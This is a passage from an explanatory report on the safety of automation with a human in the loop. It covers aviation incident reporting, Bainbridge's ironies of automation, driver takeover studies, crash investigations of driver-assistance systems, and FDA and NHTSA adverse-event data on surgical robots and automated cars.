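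The reports also can't be used to calculate how often each airline's flights lead to a report, because NASA removes the airlines' names. This confidentiality persuades people to report, but it makes the reports harder to use as statistics. Aviation gets its rates from other sources. Accident rates come from compulsory accident reports and flight hours. Many airlines also automatically check recorded flight data for events such as unstable approaches, which shows how often they happen. Pilots' reports can help explain why.

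After the second MAX crash, the Dallas Morning News found at least five complaints about the aircraft in the ASRS database. Two pilots had described the nose dropping just after they switched on the autopilot. MCAS works only with the autopilot off, so they probably had a different problem. After the Lion Air crash, a captain had complained that the flight manual was badly inadequate. That complaint was correct, and one such report was enough reason to look into the manual, although five reports could not show that the MAX was more dangerous than other aircraft.

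Several AI researchers want a similar system for their own field. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) cites ASRS as a precedent for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI. The database draws largely on press articles and other published accounts, whereas an ASRS report usually comes from someone who was there.

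## What happens when a person must take over

The middle levels of every autonomy scale depend on a person who watches the machine and steps in when it cannot continue. Safety analyses in aviation may assume that pilots are certain to do this, but that assumption failed in the 737 MAX. Psychologists had explained decades earlier why people do this job badly.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known explanation comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator therefore keeps the rare and difficult work but loses the routine work that used to provide practice.

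Operators' skills fade without use. A practised operator brings a process to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while an unpractised one overshoots and has to correct. They then can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their last correction. People usually have to take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than normal operation requires. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time were relying on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience.

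Attention fades much faster. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Attention may also lapse in people who approve an AI agent's actions one after another.

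The alarm may also come late, because an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. In February 1985 an engine on a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot held the aircraft steady against the uneven thrust while the crew dealt with the engine. When the captain switched the autopilot off, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before he regained control.

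Understanding a situation takes time. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over within seconds must act on very little information.

These problems get worse as the machine becomes more reliable, because its supervisor gets less practice and has less reason to pay attention. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training.

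### In the cockpit

Experiments with pilots support parts of this argument. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to scan the instruments and fly by hand, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. The study was small, but it suggests that understanding is a bigger problem than manual skill.

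Automation can also help a crew think. Bainbridge cites a study in which pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency. The autopilot may have freed them to think about the emergency.

Air France flight 447 is the best-known case of a takeover that went wrong. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, with the captain resting, when ice crystals blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft lost its automatic protection against stalling. One of the two co-pilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

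The sensors had recovered within about a minute, and holding the aircraft's attitude and power would probably have been enough. According to the French investigators, neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. Later it stopped whenever the measured speed became too low for the computers to accept. It started again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to trigger the warning. This design would have confused a well-practised crew too, so lost practice is only part of the explanation.

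### How long drivers take

Drivers usually have only seconds to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants in total. The experiments measured the time from a warning, or from when a hazard appeared, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 130 kilometres an hour travels about 98 metres. Averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

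| Comparison | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Doing a visual task with hands free | 0.29 seconds longer |
| Having more time before the hazard or limit | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Taking over for the second time in the experiment | 1.00 second shorter |
| Hearing a warning rather than only seeing one (few studies) | 1.41 seconds shorter |

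Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time, so takeover time isn't purely a measure of ability. People hurry when they have to, and otherwise they finish what they are doing. Practice also has a large effect, which is a problem because drivers may go months without a takeover. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time*, a later meta-analysis of 42 papers, separates side tasks by whether they occupy the eyes, ears, hands or mind. In Zhang and colleagues' statistical model, only visual tasks and handheld devices clearly slowed people down.

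Real drivers probably perform worse than all these figures suggest. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and the participants knew they were in an experiment. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that some individuals took much longer than the averages, and that collisions come from those slow cases. They also stress that the analysis measured how fast people took over, not how well. A takeover after two seconds counts as fast even if the driver swerves into the next lane.

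### Drivers who stop watching

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres, to avoid braking for false alarms, and relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies. The car gave its warning 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any operator to react.

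The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip. She looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing little about their complacency. Some months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car. Under SAE's definitions the car was a level 4 prototype, but its operator had to supervise it constantly, as a level 2 driver does.

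Ordinary drivers have no employer to supervise them. In April 2024, NHTSA closed a long investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, a level 2 system. In 211 of the 467 relevant crashes it identified, the Tesla hit something ahead even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Tesla had recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger attention checks through a software update. But cars with the update also crashed, and NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the update had worked, as Weatherbed reported in The Verge.

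In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating 58 incidents in which cars using Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable level 2 system, broke traffic laws, for example by running red lights. A separate inquiry into crashes in poor visibility moved to a more detailed stage on 18 March 2026, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). NHTSA will examine whether the system can detect that its view has deteriorated and how it alerts the driver. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths in November, though a system being engaged does not show that it caused the crash.

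The newest federal inquiry concerns comma.ai, which sells devices that owners install in ordinary cars to run its driver assistance software, openpilot. NHTSA opened the inquiry, which covers about 30,000 devices, on 21 September 2026 after five crashes. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the cars hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. NHTSA quotes comma.ai's claim that openpilot can "drive for hours without intervention", although the company also tells drivers to stay ready to take over at all times.

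In one of the fatal crashes, a Toyota hit a stopped emergency vehicle in Louisiana in February 2026. IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, matches the crash to a police account of an empty police car standing in the left lane with its warning lights on. Two passengers in the back of the Toyota died. The car was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by outsiders, so the device's maker had not written all the software the driver was supervising. Comma.ai's devices have a camera that checks for distraction, and the company warns on its website that openpilot may respond poorly to stationary vehicles. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the crashes.

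### When a better machine is less safe

The risk of a crash depends on how often the system needs a person to take over and how often the person fails to do so. Suppose a level 2 system needs help once in 1,000 hours, and a driver who is watching the road fails to help once in 1,000 times. That gives one crash per million hours. Suppose a level 3 system needs help only once in 10,000 hours, but its driver is reading and fails once in 50 times. That gives one crash per 500,000 hours, so the crash rate doubles even though the system needs help a tenth as often. To keep the crash rate the same, the level 3 system would have to need help one-twentieth as often as the level 2 system.

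These numbers are invented, but people in experiments did take over more slowly at higher levels. Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of 2.14 seconds at level 2 and 2.80 seconds at level 3 and above. Part of the gap arises because people in level 3 experiments more often had side tasks and longer warnings, though some of it remained after the researchers allowed for side tasks and urgency.

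The argument assumes that level 2 drivers watch the road. If they too fail once in 50 times, the level 3 system in the example is ten times safer. Level 3 also has the advantage of matching how people behave. Carmakers have sold too few level 3 cars, with too many restrictions, for crash statistics to show which effect is larger. A regulator cannot assume that a good record at level 2 means level 3 will be safe, because the person's job changes between the two.

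### Ways around the problem

One response is to monitor the driver, but the evidence for this is mixed, and much depends on the system's design. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) examines two crashes in early 2024 involving Ford's BlueCruise, which uses a camera to track the driver's eyes. In San Antonio, the driver looked at the centre screen for four of the last five seconds before the crash. The system warned him only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and he reset that timer three times by glancing at the road for at most 0.4 seconds. In Philadelphia, the driver was drunk and probably using a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated her position, the system recorded a person looking at the phone as looking at the road.

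The Fords offered little protection. Above 65 miles an hour, their cruise control ignored stationary vehicles by design, to avoid braking for road signs and bridges. In both cases the car in front had swerved around the stopped vehicles moments before, so an attentive driver had at least some chance of avoiding them.

Better monitoring is available. Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety rating programme, expects a warning when a driver looks away for a total of 10 seconds out of 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, so this rule should have triggered a warning. But he had already received two warnings in that time. In a study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 14 people drove a Tesla for about a month each. They learned to respond quickly to its attention reminders,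 but they also did more things unrelated to driving around the time the reminders appeared.

Longer warnings help if the system can detect the problem in advance. According to one review cited by Zhang and colleagues, less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver; according to another, ten seconds is adequate. Under UN Regulation 157, the rule for level 3 lane keeping, the driver normally gets at least ten seconds before the car starts to stop by itself. A car can give that much notice of a motorway exit, but not of a ladder that has just fallen off a lorry.

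For sudden failures, Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. Shutdown suits a bone-milling robot well, because the surgeon can stop the cutter and then think. An aircraft can't stop in the air, but it can sometimes recover automatically. One system pulls F-16 fighters up just before they would hit the ground, and the US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. For cars, a safe stop removes the need for an instant takeover, but a car that stops in a traffic lane becomes a new hazard, like the stationary vehicles that the Fords hit.

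Some companies skip level 3. In 2013 Waymo, then part of Google, tested a motorway system on employees and filmed some of them using phones, putting on make-up and napping at up to 56 miles an hour. It then gave up on features that need a driver to take over. By July 2025 its system had driven more than 100 million miles, according to NHTSA, so the approach is practical. But skipping level 3 also removes a person who might catch the machine's mistakes. NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car with no safety operator drove past a stopped school bus while children were getting off, and thought similar incidents had probably happened before. Companies that skip level 3 also still need human supervision during development, when safety drivers have to do the same job as the operator in Tempe.

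## What adverse-event reports show about surgical robots

Surgeons sometimes have to take over from a failing robot, and some of these cases are recorded publicly. Manufacturers must tell the FDA when a medical device in the United States harms a patient or has a fault that could harm a future patient. The FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). MAUDE is a good source on how surgical robots fail, but it doesn't reliably show how often, and it contains very little about autonomy.

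### How a report reaches the FDA

Nearly all reports on surgical robots come from manufacturers. According to FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, a manufacturer must report any death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to one if it happened again. It has 30 days from learning of the event, or five working days if the public needs protection quickly. Under the regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, the information can come "from any source", so the reporting period can begin with a surgeon's phone call or a lawsuit.

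Hospitals have narrower reporting duties. They must report a device-related death to both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days, but a serious injury normally only to the manufacturer. They do not have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody. Surgeons, nurses and patients may report any problem voluntarily. The FDA will therefore probably never learn of a near miss unless somebody at the hospital chooses to report it to the agency or the manufacturer.

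A MAUDE report gives the device, the date, the type of event (death, injury or malfunction), codes for the fault and its effect on the patient, and any comments from the manufacturer. It also includes a written description, which is often the most useful part. In one report on a robotic heart or chest operation, an electronic component failed and the robot stopped with an unrecoverable error. The surgeon continued by working the camera by hand instead of switching to ordinary surgery. The operation ran very long, the carbon dioxide used to keep the surgical space open leaked out, and the patient was hurt. The failed component, poor training for such errors and possibly the surgeon's decision all contributed, but the report form has only one field for the type of event.

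An adverse-event report does not establish that the device caused the harm. A company can file one and still deny that its product was at fault. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* also warns against using the reports to calculate rates, follow trends or compare devices. People fail to report events, reports contain mistakes, and the FDA does not know how often hospitals use each device.

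### Fourteen years of reports

The most complete study of surgical robots in MAUDE, *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016), uses the data to calculate rates anyway, with some care. The team wrote software to search 2.9 million records for robots used in keyhole surgery and to extract details from the written descriptions, then checked the results by hand. Most of the reports are about the da Vinci.

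One study found 10,624 adverse-event reports about surgical robots for 2000 to 2013, when US surgeons did about 1.75 million robotic operations. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. The other 1,028 had no clear type. Another 160 events involved an injury, but the reporter filed them as a malfunction or as "other".

From 2007 onwards, the rate of reported injuries and deaths stayed roughly level at about 83 per 100,000 operations. Between 2006 and 2013, the annual number of reports of all kinds rose about 32-fold, while the number of operations rose tenfold. Much of the late growth was in reports of broken instruments, and Alemzadeh and colleagues suggest that it came partly from a 2012 change in how the manufacturer reported broken cables.

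The table shows the main kinds of malfunction. "Converted" means the surgeon finished the operation without the robot. Some reports fall into more than one row.

| Problem | Reports | Classed as injury | Classed as death | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnt or broken pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 | 38 |
| Damaged instrument covers or electrical arcing | 1,111 | 193 | 0 | 18 |
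| Instruments moved without a command, or did not work | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | 93 |
| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 | 330 |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 18 | 0 | 145 |
| Other faults, such as broken cables | 5,092 | 55 | 1 | 62 |

The third row sounds most like a machine acting on its own, but it also includes instruments that the robot failed to recognise. A fault that makes an arm jerk involves no decision by the robot, so these events are evidence about reliability, not autonomy.

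System errors are closer to the takeovers that drivers and pilots face. They occur when the robot's safety checks find a fault it cannot fix. The surgical team then restarts the robot, finishes by another method or postpones the operation. Surgeons switched to another method in 62 per cent of these cases, but reporters classed only 24 of the 536 as injuries or deaths. This is mildly encouraging evidence that shutting down the robot is a workable fallback in surgery.

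From 2007 to 2013, 52 deaths were reported per 100,000 robotic operations in heart, chest, head and neck surgery, compared with 6 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. Conversions were three times as common. Injuries were also more common (91 against 72), but that difference could be due to chance. The patients and operations probably explain much of the difference in deaths, since heart surgery is dangerous with or without a robot. Alemzadeh and colleagues also point out that surgeons in these fields had less experience with robots. Their data don't include surgery without robots, so they cannot show whether the robot made the operations more or less safe.

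The reports contain little information about causes. Alemzadeh and colleagues read the descriptions of 86 deaths and 410 injuries from before 2013. Reporters attributed half the deaths to the inherent risks of surgery and 7 per cent to mistakes by the surgical team, and gave no usable cause for nearly a third. Of the injuries, 62 per cent involved a device malfunction and 7 per cent a mistake by staff.

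Lawsuits show almost the opposite pattern. In *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues (2026) reviewed US malpractice cases over robotic surgery and found that negligent surgery was the most common claim, at 82 per cent. Manufacturers and distributors file about 98 per cent of MAUDE reports on these robots, and people are less likely to report a surgeon's slip to a database of device problems. Malpractice lawyers, meanwhile, look for a negligent surgeon, so neither source gives the true split between human and machine error.

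### Missing reports and missing operations

MAUDE contains only some of the events it is meant to cover. Hospitals that published their own records had malfunctions in an average of 3 per cent of robotic operations, while the MAUDE count is equivalent to 0.46 per cent. If the hospitals' average held for the whole country, there would have been about 52,000 malfunctions, rather than the 8,061 in MAUDE. Part of the gap may exist because hospitals can count trivial faults that no law requires anyone to report.

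The number of operations is also uncertain. MAUDE has no field for it, so Alemzadeh and colleagues took it from the manufacturer's annual reports. For 2004 to 2009, they measured the bars in graphs from the company's investor presentations. They had no figure for heart, chest, head and neck surgery, so they assumed these made up whatever remained after subtracting the other specialties. An error in that remainder would directly change the high death rate.

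Late reports cause a different problem. Nearly two-thirds of the deaths and injuries in the 14-year record (996 of 1,535) were reported to the FDA in 2013. The rate per operation looks level only because Alemzadeh and colleagues calculated it from the date of each event, so many of the 2013 reports must describe operations from earlier years. The FDA and the press had raised concerns about robotic surgery early in 2013, which probably prompted some of these reports. A rate calculated at the end of 2012 from the reports received by then would have been far too low.

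More recent studies of all medical devices suggest that late reporting is still common. One, published in the BMJ in 2025, covered 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to the end of 2022. According to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late*, manufacturers filed 71 per cent within 30 days and 9 per cent after more than 180 days, while another 15.5 per cent had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. According to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, 22.4 per cent of reports on high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9 per cent for low-risk ones. A regulator deciding on a robot's next step after six months will therefore not have all the reports.

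Some reports also cover many events at once. For years the FDA let certain manufacturers send quarterly spreadsheets that the public could not see. KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* says they reported more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions this way in 2017. The FDA ended that programme in 2019 but continued to allow summaries under other exemptions. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a November 2026 BMJ study of these summaries. In 57 per cent of them, the manufacturer had identified no problem with the device or its use. In 11 per cent, it had wrongly stated that the report covered a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events.

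The FDA announced in March 2026 that the Adverse Event Monitoring System would replace MAUDE by the end of May and publish reports in real time. MAUDE was still in use that summer, since The Capitol Forum published its *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) in August. Faster publication will help people notice clusters of reports, but it won't provide the number of operations needed to calculate event rates.

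Keenan and colleagues convert the rate of 83.4 injuries and deaths per 100,000 operations into about 8.3 per 1,000 hours of operating, assuming that a routine operation takes 2.5 hours. That figure is about 25 times too high. At 2.5 hours each, 100,000 operations take 250,000 hours, so the rate should be 0.33 per 1,000 hours.

### Screws in the wrong place

Spine robots guide surgeons in placing screws in the vertebrae, close to the spinal cord and nerves. *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots* (Kirchner, Kim et al., 2022) found 263 usable MAUDE reports from August 2017 to November 2021, describing 265 events. In 163 of these events, at least one screw was misplaced. Surgeons corrected most of the misplaced screws during the operation or left them alone, but 25 events led to a second operation and 14 to nerve injury.

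In another 58 events, all near misses, somebody noticed that the robot was imprecise before any screw went in. A surgeon who spots a bad alignment and starts again has little reason to report it, so surgeons may well catch most of the errors, rather than the quarter or so implied by comparing 58 with 163.

The counts for individual robots are also easy to misread. Two models from one maker, Mazor, account for 212 of the 265 events, but Mazor had been selling spine robots since 2004 and had most of the market, so Kirchner and colleagues decline to rank the products. Reports on the ROSA ONE mostly describe mechanical and software failures, while those on the Mazor robots mostly describe misplaced screws. This may be because the machines fail differently or because their makers have different ideas of what to report.

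These reports don't contradict the evidence in favour of the robots. Kirchner and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of randomised trials in which surgeons using robots positioned 31 of 1,140 screws poorly, fewer than surgeons working freehand. But much of the published evidence comes from busy specialist centres or industry-funded studies. It includes few second operations for misplaced screws, with a single case in one trial of 298 screws. The MAUDE reports include 25 such events. They cannot show how common these events are, but they do show that they happen in ordinary hospitals, which surgeons learning to use the robots should know.

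### The TruDi navigation system

The most disputed recent case involves TruDi, a device that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations but does not move anything itself. In 2021 its seller Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the software would use machine learning. Reuters compared adverse-event reports from before and after the change in an investigation that Tuoi Tre News republished as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026).

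The FDA received eight reports on TruDi in the roughly three years it was on the market before the change, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to the reports. Most of these cases allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

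The two periods differ in length, so the first step is to turn the counts into yearly figures:

Before: 8 reports / 3 years = 2.7 a year

After: 100 reports / 4 years = 25 a year

The yearly number of reports rose about 9.4-fold, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Eight reports in three years would be compatible with a long-run average of up to about five a year, and even from that average the increase would be nearly fivefold. The injury figures are much weaker evidence because they start from a single case.

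But the number of reports depends on three things:

reports = operations × problems per operation × share of problems reported

Reuters gives no figures for the first or the third. The next table uses invented values to show how much they matter.

| Change in yearly operations | Change in share of problems reported | Implied change in problems per operation |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 9.4 times as many |
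| Tripled | None | 3.1 times as many |
| Tripled | Doubled | 1.6 times as many |
| Five times as many | Doubled | Slightly fewer |
| Halved | None | 19 times as many |

Devices often have few users in their first three years, so use of TruDi probably grew somewhat after that. Publicity and lawsuits can raise the share of problems that people report, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports on one incident. These factors could together explain the whole ninefold rise, and they would have to if TruDi stayed as safe as before. The company knows how many operations surgeons did with TruDi each year and could settle much of the question by publishing those numbers.

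Even a real rise in problems per operation would not show that machine learning caused it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the device, its AI and any injury. Both stroke patients blame the AI in Texas lawsuits, and Acclarent denies their allegations. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, did both operations, which makes it harder to isolate the device's role.

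Acclarent said the new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. Most of the injury reports, however, concern the position of the instruments, which a navigation system presumably had to show before 2021 as well. The new software could have disrupted that function, or the fault could be older. To find out, investigators would need the software version and the device logs from each operation, and MAUDE has no separate field for either.

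### Reports and recalls of AI devices

Reuters also counted at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 on devices on the FDA's list of products using AI. The list has 1,357 entries, so this is about one report per device over nearly five years. Only about 115 of the reports mention software, algorithms or programming.

These low numbers could mean that the algorithms rarely fail or that their failures are hard to see. If software mislabels part of a scan and the doctor corrects it, nobody is injured and probably nobody files a report. If the doctor misses the error, nobody may ever connect the patient's later trouble with the software. According to the engineering company StarFish Medical, Babic and colleagues looked at about 950 AI devices and found that most of the reports came from two of them and did not concern the algorithms. The company adds that MAUDE has no way to record failures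 specific to AI, such as accuracy gradually declining as patients come to differ from those in the training data.

The findings also depend on who investigates. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16, concluded that its device had missed only one, and attributed some of the others to problems displaying the data. It may be right, but outsiders can't check because it declined to explain fully what had happened in each case.

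Recalls are stronger evidence, because a company usually recalls a product only after finding something to correct. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale published a study of AI device recalls in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025. Reuters reports that they linked 60 devices to 182 recalls, 43 per cent of which came within a year of authorisation. This was about twice the figure for all devices authorised under similar rules.

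Early recalls suggest that some devices went on sale with faults that more testing might have found. These faults may not involve the AI, since a company may recall an AI-assisted scanner for a loose cable. The devices averaged three recalls each, so a few products could account for much of the total. A quick recall can also be a sign that a company is watching its product closely.

Regulators rely more heavily on this imperfect record because they have so little evidence from before devices are sold. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials and publications on every device on the FDA's list. Only three had been studied for outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or hospital readmission.

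### What is missing about autonomy

MAUDE has no field for the level of autonomy. The closest field records who was operating the device, but not how much the device was doing by itself. The fault codes don't record this either. openFDA, the FDA's public data service, lists about 18,900 uses of the code "Unintended Movement" between May and September 2026 and 9,400 of "Computer Software Problem". Neither code distinguishes a machine carrying out its own plan from one following a surgeon's hand.

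Neither Alemzadeh and colleagues nor Kirchner and colleagues sort their events by level of autonomy. Someone could try to do so by matching the product names in MAUDE to published ratings of each robot. But most cleared robots are at level 1, and the few above it do very different operations, so a comparison between levels would mostly reflect how risky the operations are. The ratings also give the highest level a robot can reach, which may not be the level it was operating at when something went wrong.

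The 14-year study is therefore mainly a record of level 1 robots, where the surgeon controls every movement. It is a useful baseline and shows that keeping a person in control does not prevent electrical burns or broken instruments. It is not evidence that robots at level 3 or 4 would be safer or more dangerous.

TruDi fits the LASR scale even less well. An operation with TruDi alone counts as level 0 because there is no robot, and the surgeon makes every movement and decision. Yet if the screen shows an instrument a few millimetres from its true position, even a careful surgeon may do the wrong thing. The surgeon is also poorly placed to catch the error, having turned to the screen because the instrument is hard to see. An autopilot and a monitor that share one sensor have the same weakness. EASA's aviation scale would include TruDi, since its lowest level covers software that only informs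 or advises.

Autonomy may soon matter more to the FDA. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to the law firm Katten, the paper suggests setting requirements by both clinical importance and level of autonomy. If the agency does this, checking whether the levels predict harm will require reports that record which function was active, which software version was running, and whether a person stepped in.

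Working out how often surgical robots fail also requires knowing how many operations went well. The FDA has been trying to build an "active" system that finds problems in health records, insurance claims and registries instead of waiting for reports. In principle, these records also cover uneventful operations, so they could supply that number. One of the first two products in the programme is robotic equipment for removing gallbladders. But ICIJ's *US government audit identifies ‘challenges’ in FDA’s monitoring of medical devices* reports that the work has stalled because hospitals and insurers rarely record which device was used, and the FDA cannot require them to. Auditors put the cost of the system at about $8 million a year. The FDA asked Congress for an extra $3 million for 2024 and did not get it.

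## What crash reports show about automated driving

In the United States, a company's duty to report a crash depends on the system's autonomy level. The FDA's reports on surgical robots, by contrast, do not record the level. Sorting crashes by level helps regulators find faults, but the reporting rules differ too much between levels for anyone to compare the counts directly. Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for researchers to calculate a crash rate.

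### Who reports what

In 2021, NHTSA first issued an order requiring companies to report crashes that involve driver assistance or automated driving systems. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), requires carmakers, software developers and fleet operators to report certain crashes on public roads if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. The order separates level 2 driver assistance from automated driving systems, which are levels 3 to 5 and include prototypes that still have a safety driver.

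| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody dies or goes to hospital for treatment | Report | Report | Five days |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report | Report | Five days |
| An airbag deploys in any vehicle | Report | Report | Five days |
| A tow truck removes any vehicle | No report | Report | Five days |
| Property damage probably exceeds $1,000 | No report | Report | 15th of next month |
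| Damage is smaller, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle | No report | Report | 15th of next month |

The five days begin when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story it has not checked. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

The current rules took effect on 16 June 2025. Before then, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes, and they had to report every crash of an automated driving system, however minor. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the one-day limit forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. The amendment also added the damage threshold, removed tow-aways from the level 2 list and ended most duplicate reports. A drop in reports after June 2025 may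 therefore reflect the new rules rather than safer cars. NHTSA reviewed the order in spring 2026 and kept it unchanged.

Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold three items from the public as business secrets: the software version, whether the car was within its operating domain, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA still receives the full text, but outsiders need these items to judge whether a system failed under the conditions it was built for. Hill and Parkinson raise this problem when discussing the three fatal Tesla crashes they reported in November 2026.

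Crash reports work well for alerting regulators to faults. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a developer of driverless cars, after identifying 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, the cars had changed lanes into other vehicles' paths and failed to stop for slow or stationary ones, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles to correct how they changed lanes. The company said its incidents per mile had been falling, which may be true, but NHTSA could recognise a repeated fault without knowing the crash rate.

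### Why the counts mislead

NHTSA expects about 5,425 crash reports a year on automated driving systems and 3,704 on level 2 systems, although carmakers have put level 2 systems in millions of cars and robotaxi fleets number in the thousands. These totals are a poor measure of relative danger because nearly half of the expected reports on automated driving systems (2,615) concern minor crashes that no company would have to report at level 2.

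Companies also learn about robotaxi crashes more reliably than about crashes of level 2 cars. A robotaxi operator has sensor recordings of nearly every bump. A level 2 car usually belongs to a private owner, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the manufacturer may never hear of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. Some carmakers receive data from their cars almost immediately after a crash, so they may report more crashes than competitors whose cars transmit little.

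A fairer comparison would use only crashes in which an airbag deployed, since both groups must report those. It would still need mileage, which the order does not require anyone to report. Tesla publishes some figures for its level 2 system. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post critical of the company, counts 950 airbag crashes in the first nine months of 2026, well over twice as many as a year earlier. But Tesla's customers also drove more miles with the system, and the share of those miles off the highway rose from 36 to 42 per cent between the company's November 2025 and October 2026 reports. City streets are harder to drive on, so even a rise in crashes per mile would not show that the software had got worse.

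Crash records do not always show who was driving. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a Tesla robotaxi that stopped at a dead end in Houston. A remote operator took control and drove it into a tree stump at two miles an hour. The crash appears among those of automated driving systems, though a person was steering.

### Waymo against human drivers

The best independent study comes from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars drove 50 million miles without a driver in that time. The human figures came from police crash records and government mileage estimates for the same urban areas. They excluded freeways, which the driverless cars did not yet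 use.

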